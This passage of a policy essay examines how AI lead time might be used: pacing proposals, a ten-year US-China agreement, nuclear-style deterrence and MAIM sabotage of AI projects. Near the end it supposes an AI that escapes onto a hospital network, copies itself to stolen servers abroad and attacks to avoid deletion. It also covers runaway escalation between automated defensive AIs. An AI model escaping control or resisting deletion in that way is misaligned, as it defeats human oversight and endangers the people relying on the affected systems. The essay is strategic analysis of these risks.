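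His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic immediately committed to that step. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, to the extent that it can be verified. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of this coordination, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

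Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for alignment research. He would limit any slowdown to the length of the democracies' lead over China, so he also wants them to keep that lead as large as possible. But the lead averages about seven months, so a one-year slowdown would leave the democracies about five months behind if China's pace didn't change.

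The New Indian Express similarly criticizes Amodei for asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It cites a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control and how sure the players are that there is a prize. In one outcome, which the preprint calls "Subversion", the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. In the model, cutting the follower's chip supply doesn't end the sprint, but greater fear of a catastrophe does. Giving China evidence about accidents might therefore do more than export controls. However, chip controls could still slow the sprint, which would give the leader more time to be careful even if the follower never changes its mind.

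The best defense of Amodei's position is that each month of slowing down may shorten the lead by less than a month. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work so closely. Besides copying models and methods, Chinese companies can wait to buy training data until the price has fallen. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to follow.

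ChinaTalk considers two ways to slow down. The first is to limit how much computing power companies use or how far they automate their research. This would shorten the lead but probably not eliminate it. Giving up half of American computing power would shorten it by about three and a quarter months, by the earlier estimate. The second is to hold finished models back for longer. If American companies held each model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the real gap might stay the same or even grow.

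Holding models back gives testers more time, but as ChinaTalk points out, it isn't pacing, because the companies' private models keep improving. It would also widen the gap between the models a company has and those outside reviewers have seen. The estimate of 13 to 14 months applies only if copying can be stopped. Anthropic says its new measures have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Companies can hide a model's reasoning, but competitors can still learn from the code it writes and the actions it takes, which customers see when they use it for programming.

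If copying stopped completely, a one-year slowdown would use up most of the resulting lead, and a two-year slowdown would exceed it. The second year would depend on an agreement with China or on Chinese progress also slowing.

Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the plan within days, while the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*.

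American policy had already put speed first. The White House's AI plan is titled "Winning the Race", and 80,000 Hours quotes Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". In a January 2026 AI strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the military to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. Lead time has two competing uses, and this policy gives nearly all of it to speed. That makes sense if rivals are the main danger, but if the main danger is an AI outside human control, the United States could win the race and be the first country to lose control of its own systems.

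In a second essay, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get to powerful AI first, and promises that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would know when it had reached that point. He also finds that companies have let evaluators in but, to protect trade secrets, have not given them the full employee-like access that was promised. This weakens the whole plan, which relies on evaluators to verify that everyone is slowing down.

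### Ten years by agreement

A defender whose lead doesn't give it enough time could seek a truce with its rivals to gain more. A commentary published by LawAI argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race for a powerful military technology is. If both sides get the technology at about the same time, the balance of power stays the same and neither side has to gamble on winning.

A close race may also make cheating more attractive, since a small secret gain could put the cheater ahead. A country two years ahead can survive learning six months late that its rival broke the agreement, but one level with its rival might not.

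*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes such an agreement between the United States and China in detail. The delay in its scenario runs from 2030, when superintelligence would otherwise have arrived, to 2040. Kokotajlo and the other writers present the scenario as a recommendation they consider plausible enough to aim for, not as a prediction.

Ten years is longer than any lead in the four plans above. That much time would make slow human review of defensive work much more practical. As long as each country kept its word, neither would have to choose between caution and staying ahead. The extra time wouldn't shorten the engineer's twenty minutes during an attack, but it would give hospitals ten years to add barriers.

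The agreement still has a deadline of its own. It works only if

time a cheater needs to build dangerous AI > time to detect it + time to agree on a response + time to stop it

Suppose a secret project needs eight months and inspectors find it after five. If shutting it down takes one month, governments have two months to agree on what to do. The people who must approve the response are heads of state and their advisers, who may disagree about whether the evidence is good enough.

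A better way of training AI could greatly shorten the time the cheater needs. One commenter on the announcement argued that limits on large data centers aren't enough, because researchers may find and publish a method that produces superhuman AI on modest hardware. If a hidden project has 1 percent of the computing power that dangerous AI would need with current methods, a method a hundred times as efficient would make up the difference. A second commenter noted that Plan A makes this worse because it gets most of its AI progress from more computing power while holding back better methods, so any breakthrough would arrive in a world with far more chips to run it on.

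Defenders of Plan A replied that it does include significant efforts to slow research on methods. The first critic wanted to go further by restricting what researchers may tell each other, as governments do with nuclear secrets. Plan A instead requires research ideas to be public. Kokotajlo said he was open to stricter rules if they had enough political support, but he said limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe.

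Secrecy could also make the agreement less stable. Another participant asked what would happen if only the two governments knew about an extremely efficient method. Each could run superintelligent AI without the other being able to tell. The agreement would then last only if both feared losing control enough to hold back even while suspecting the other of cheating, which would be much harder to achieve than getting them to sign.

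Other critics thought ten years was too short. Some preferred the scenario's alternative, Plan S, which aims to gain more than 25 years. One argued that the extra time could be used to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide what to build. Kokotajlo thought an improvement on that scale across the whole population was very unlikely even within 60 years. Another commenter would keep the agreement but limit the supply of chips instead of focusing on research methods, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Limiting chips would also leave less hardware for a cheater if a better method appeared.

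According to one reader, the planners expect the agreement to break down eventually, so they want to slow AI only enough for alignment research to get ahead. If it broke down after four years, the United States and China would be racing again, with whatever safety research they had finished and perhaps a smaller gap between them. An American government that expected this would want to keep its lead during the agreement, and China would have the same reason to use the time to catch up.

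## Deterrence as a substitute for fast decisions

Plan A works only if both governments sign it, but deterrence can work without any agreement because each government holds back for fear of what the other would do. A defender that can deter its rival has less need to decide quickly, and may not need a lead at all.

### Weapons that can wait

A missile fired from Russia would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), and one fired from a submarine closer to the coast might take half as long. If all of America's missiles were in silos whose positions Russia knew, the president would have to fire them before the Russian warheads landed or risk losing them. Firing based on radar and satellite reports, before anything has exploded, is called *launch on warning*.

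The president has only the time left over from the other steps in responding to an attack. Sensors must detect the launch, officers must judge whether it is real, a commander must explain the options, and crews must carry out the order. A 1975 RAND report estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president decided (described in National Security Archive, 2019). If the incoming missile arrives in 15 minutes, that leaves about eight minutes for detection, briefing and decision. Even with the longer flight from Russia, analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide, and nobody can reverse the order afterwards.

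Now suppose some of the missiles are on submarines that Russia can't find. The president can wait to see whether the attack is real, find out who launched it and talk to allies, because the submarines can still retaliate. Russia knows this beforehand, so it has much less to gain from a surprise attack. The submarines give the president hours or days to decide instead of ten minutes, and they would do so even if the country's weapons were fewer and worse than its rival's. Weapons that can survive an attack can therefore give a country time to decide even without a capability lead.

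In a later edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) shows why small leads matter less when both sides have large forces. He supposes that a country needs 100 missiles left after an attack in order to retaliate, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of them. If the country starts with 200 missiles, the attacker needs just over 200. If it starts with 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. The attacker needs about as many missiles as the country in the first case but about three times as many in the last, so with large forces neither side has to panic when it falls a little behind.

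The hospital's unplugged backup disk also lets the engineer decide slowly, but it works by restoring what the intruder destroyed, even if the intruder didn't know about it. Submarines can't restore a city. They protect people only by deterring an attack, so the attacker has to know about them and care what they would do.

Survivable weapons let a president wait but don't require it. The United States had missile submarines and still wrote launch on warning into its war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Critics point to several false warnings during the Cold War, any of which could have started a nuclear war if the president had launched in response. Defenders say that a president can always choose to wait, and that having both options deters an attacker better. The Council on Foreign Relations describes much the same disagreement today.

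In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress ordered, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) recommended keeping the option of a quick launch while making the weapons and their communications harder to destroy. When considering decision time, they worried most about an attack on the national leadership. Submarines that survive don't give the president more time if nobody can send them orders, so the approval loop has to survive too. At the hospital, this would mean making sure the intruder can't disable the engineer's phone.

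### When fear is a reason to attack

Two sides may both prefer peace and still attack each other. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether rational calculation could lead to this. In the version in his book, an armed householder meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defense.

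Give peace a value of 1 for each side, a successful surprise attack a value of *h*, being surprised −*h*, and a war that both start at once 0. If the other side will attack with probability *P*, then holding back is worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph* on average and attacking is worth (1 − *P*)*h*. Holding back is better whenever

*P* < 1 − *h*

If peace is worth 1 to a side and a surprise attack is worth 0.9, the side holds back only while it thinks the chance of being attacked is below 10 percent. If submarines reduce the value of surprise to 0.2, it can hold back at any chance below 80 percent, so it can respond to an ambiguous radar signal by investigating it.

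A large enough lead in AI could make a surprise attack more valuable again, for example by making it possible to find an enemy's nuclear-armed submarines. Schelling wrote that the navy had to keep looking for better ways to detect submarines, but that perhaps everyone should hope the problem had no solution. An AI far better at science than people might solve it. So nuclear weapons give a country time to decide only as long as no rival's AI can defeat them.

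Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply the Cold War lesson to AI fairly directly. They propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient instead of racing to build human-level AI first. If a country can absorb the first blow and recover, its leaders have less reason to attack when they hear that a rival is close to a breakthrough. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds mutual restraint and assurances.

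### Keeping every project easy to sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that the vulnerability of AI projects to sabotage could create stability. They expect that any great power threatened with domination by a rival's AI would sabotage the project before it was finished. If every country expects this, none has much reason to start such a project. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

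The United States and China, the main parties, would each threaten the other's most advanced AI projects. A country might begin by covertly sabotaging a training run, move to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centers, and finally threaten things unrelated to AI. The most important threshold is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI does AI research without people. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) quotes Hendrycks' example of "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research".

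Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, find the threat of sabotage believable because leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that most laboratories have lax security and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They expect that a project that protected itself against all of this would fall behind its competitors. To keep sabotage from turning into war, they want governments to make clear how their countermeasures would escalate, and to accept inspections. The original paper also recommends building data centers far from cities.

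Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens, so a country with nuclear-armed submarines can take its time responding. Under MAIM, the threat is to stop a rival's project before it finishes, which means a country that relies on sabotage has to act while the project is still within reach.

MAIM could make human approval much less of a competitive disadvantage. If any company that let AI do all the research would be sabotaged, a company wouldn't fall behind by keeping its reviewers, because its rival couldn't safely remove its own. The reviewers would also be evidence that the company hadn't fully automated its research. But an inspector can count chips much more easily than check whether a reviewer understood a result. A company could employ people who approve everything in twenty seconds and still claim that its research wasn't fully automated.

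The country that threatens sabotage has to detect the recursion, approve sabotage and carry it out before its rival has superintelligence. This deadline is much like the one for stopping a cheater under Plan A. Suppose detection takes three weeks, approval one week and sabotage two. If the recursion takes six months, the president could spend another four months negotiating. If the recursion takes three weeks, the rival has superintelligence by the time the first reliable report arrives. The country would then have to approve sabotage in advance, or set its threshold for sabotage much earlier.

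Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections are that a recursion would take months to years, while a critic they answer thinks it could take days to weeks. Nobody has observed a recursion, so a government that needs months to decide is relying on a forecast.

### Strike now or wait for proof

A defender that uses its lead to move carefully assumes that its rival will spend the time catching up rather than attacking. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a country that suspects its rival is close to a breakthrough and has to choose between attacking now and waiting for better information.

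We can put invented numbers on this choice. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the leader's project will give the leader control over it, which would cost it 100. Sabotage costs the rival 10, through retaliation and lost trade, and stops the project 80 percent of the time. If the rival waits, it will learn whether the project is dangerous and can sabotage it only if it is. But the evidence may come too late, so let *q* be the chance that sabotage is still possible by then. The average costs are

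sabotage now: 10 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 16

wait: 0.3 × (*q* × (10 + 0.2 × 100) + (1 − *q*) × 100) = 30 − 21*q*

The rival loses less by waiting than by attacking if *q* is above two-thirds. At a *q* of 90 percent, it would lose about 11 by waiting, so it holds back. At 50 percent, it would lose 19.5 by waiting, so it attacks a project that it thinks is probably harmless.

| What changes | Chance of acting in time that makes waiting better |
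|---|---|
| Nothing | Above 67% |
| The rival thinks the project is 60% likely to be dangerous | Above 90% |
| The rival thinks it is 10% likely to be dangerous | Any |
| Sabotage costs the rival twice as much | Above 22% |
| Sabotage works half as often | Above 22% |
| The leader's success would hurt the rival half as much | Above 22% |

A growing lead tends to make several of these worse at once. The rival has more reason to think the leader is close and less time left to act. If a leader extends its lead from four months to eleven, the rival's estimate of the danger might rise from 30 to 60 percent while *q* falls from 80 to 50 percent. A rival that would have waited when the lead was four months now attacks. The leader had planned on eleven months but gets only the few weeks the rival needs to prepare.

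A lead can also become so large that sabotage rarely works and the rival has no reason to try it. The leader is in most danger just before that point, because the rival can see that it will soon have its last chance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence over racing but warns that better protection could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks useless. The only threat left would be a missile strike on the data centers, a situation the paper calls dangerously unstable.

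A rival that sees a record test score learns that the leader is ahead and becomes more afraid. An inspector inside the data center may tell the rival that nobody has started a recursion, and will probably notice if somebody does, which raises *q*. A leader could therefore be open about what its systems are doing while keeping their designs secret, though this is hard when the inspector might also be a spy.

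The same problem applies to computer security. Long reviews need good protection against theft, but Hendrycks and Khoja want projects to avoid hardening themselves in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Stronger protection for the model's weights can be compatible with that if it doesn't also make the data center impossible to monitor or disable. If it does, a rival may have a reason to cut the review short.

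The leader can change the last row of the table by promising to share the benefits of its AI or to leave the rival's government alone. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that an American promise to use superintelligence only peacefully would do little to reassure Russia. A promise that the leader couldn't easily break, such as joint control over some of the chips, would be more reassuring.

### Seeing the danger and stopping it

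Arnold's main objection is that governments can count chips and data centers but can't easily detect a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though there was obvious reason to watch Chinese AI. He also describes a possible false alarm, in which China stockpiles chips for an ordinary cloud service and the United States mistakes this for a rush to build superintelligence. Research is harder to track when it is spread over many laboratories, and a spy who measures a rival's progress can also steal the rival's work.

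Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it doesn't help a government decide whether the chips are for a cloud service. Their better answer is that inspections would give the government better information. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly says that stability requires each side to have enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage, and that governments could increase both. But MIRI points out that the plan is circular, because countries are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, yet without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat. This objection holds until someone obtains inspections another way.

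The threshold is also unclear. MIRI argues that AI will take over research gradually, so a country could approach full automation in steps that each look too small to justify an attack. A model can also improve considerably after training, through better tools and instructions, so an inspector's test results may be out of date within a few months.

In response, Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. I think they are right that a vague threshold can still deter. But everyone would notice if the power grid failed, while a laboratory that goes from 80 to 90 percent automated research looks the same from outside. MIRI would put the threshold much earlier, at making advanced chips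 or concentrating them in data centers, where inspectors can count physical objects. Hendrycks and Khoja also allow for earlier thresholds, so the two sides are closer here than the exchange suggests. An earlier threshold gives people more time to approve a response, but it also means giving up some useful AI.

Critics also question whether sabotage would work. MIRI notes that developers who discover a sabotaged training run can go back to an earlier copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued more slowly.

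Deterrence that only slows AI progress may be enough for a defender that needs time for human review. If each side loses one month in four to sabotage, nine months of progress take a year, and reviewers on both sides gain three months. *Against racing to AGI* also predicts that deterrence would slow both countries. But a company under constant sabotage may have to spend those months repairing its systems, and its reviewers would have to check for enemy tampering as well as mistakes.

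Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, make what may be the most damaging objection. A country loses its project whether it gives it up or continues and suffers sabotage, so it might as well continue, since the sabotage could fail. If sabotage succeeds 80 percent of the time, a country that continues still has a one-in-five chance of superintelligence, compared with none if it stops.

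Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country that carries on has to spend money on protection and reveals how aggressive it is, so others can consider stronger measures. This concedes much of the objection, because if losing the project isn't enough of a deterrent, the deterrer has to threaten something else the country values. MIRI warns that such threats are more likely to escalate out of control. Offering the country something for stopping, such as a share in safer AI, might work better than a larger threat.

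The objection that it is hard to know who carried out an attack seems weaker. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compares MAIM unfavorably with nuclear deterrence, and Hendrycks and Khoja include this difficulty in their summary of the criticism. They respond that sabotage can stop a project even if nobody finds out who did it. That is correct, but a government that wants its sabotage to be a warning has to make sure the other side doesn't mistake it for a software fault or blame a third country.

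### Accidents at machine speed

Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, argued that accidents lead to war only when somebody decides to respond, and that people decide badly when they think waiting an hour could lose them the war. He therefore wanted forces that could wait while both sides found out what had happened. If responses are automatic, the decision can follow the accident so quickly that nobody has time to investigate.

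Suppose one country's defensive AI detects a harmless scan of its power grid from another country and scans the source in return. The second country's AI treats this as preparation for an attack and disables the server responsible. The first AI then disables two servers. If each move takes two seconds, the systems make 300 moves in the ten minutes an official needs to read the first alert. A rule that reserves severe actions for people helps only if it takes into account the combined effect of the moves.

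Schelling's work on warning systems explains how two cautious sides could cause this. A country that fears attack sets its alarm to go off on weaker evidence, which makes a false alarm more likely. Its rival sees a greater danger of mistaken attack and makes its own alarm more sensitive. If each side starts with a 1 percent risk of attacking by mistake and adds half of the other side's risk to its own, both end up at 2 percent. If each adds nine-tenths, both end up at about 10 percent. If each adds all of it, the risk keeps rising until the model breaks down. This cycle might take people months, but AI systems that adjust their own alarms could complete it in an afternoon.

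Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the flash crash of 2010 as an analogy. The crash shows how quickly programs can react to one another, but it is a poor guide to how a war between them would end. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall, most prices soon recovered, and the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. Two hostile states have no authority above them that can stop both sides at once, and nobody can undo the damage from an explosion.

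Two rival countries could agree on a pause. Schelling pointed out that after a scare, each side may be afraid to stand down first, so he suggested preparing ways for both to stand down together and to tell each other when an accident had happened. For AI systems, this might mean that both sides stop all countermeasures outside their own networks for ten minutes after a set number of exchanges. Each country could risk keeping such an agreement if its important systems would survive ten minutes of attacks by a side that cheated.

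MAIM could make these accidents more likely if governments automate it. Arnold mentions that sabotage plans might start automatically. A country that fears a three-week recursion has a reason to set them up that way. A false report could then move it up several steps of its escalation ladder before anyone looked at the evidence. If the recursion took six months, people would have time to approve each step.

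### Rivals with nothing to lose

A threat works only on someone who expects to be better off by holding back. Suppose a government values being left in peace at 80, a successful attack at 100 and the punishment for a failed one at 0. If an attack has a 30 percent chance of success, it is worth 30 on average, so the government stays at peace.

An AI that has escaped onto the hospital's network may expect the engineers to delete it as soon as they find it. If it values deletion at 0 and expects to be deleted anyway, holding back is worth about 0 to it, so even an attack with a 1 percent chance of success is worth more. The hospital can't strengthen the threat, because deletion is already the worst it can do. The AI may even attack sooner if it thinks the engineers are about to notice it.

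Such an AI may also have no single location to retaliate against. If it has copied itself onto stolen servers in ten countries, retaliation would mostly hurt the servers' owners. The AI may not care about losing any of its copies, or anything else that people could take from it. An offer might work where a threat can't, if the AI cared about something people could give it and believed they would keep their word, but a defender would be unwise to depend on that.

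MIRI's essay distinguishes *deterrence by punishment* from *deterrence by denial*, which means making an attack likely to fail. An AI that loses nothing by failing may attack anyway, but the hospital's barriers and offline backups work against it as they do against any other intruder.

MAIM is meant to prevent this situation by deterring the governments that might build such an AI. Hendrycks and Khoja say that even a country's allies would have reason to fear a recursion, since they too could suffer if it got out of control. But the threat has to work before an AI escapes. After that, bombing the data center where it began may destroy the computers its developers need to study it, while copies elsewhere keep running.

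A group that wants to kill as many people as possible, and expects to die doing it, is hard to deter with threats. So *Superintelligence Strategy* combines deterrence between states with *nonproliferation*, which means keeping dangerous AI away from such groups. Nonproliferation gets harder as open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones.
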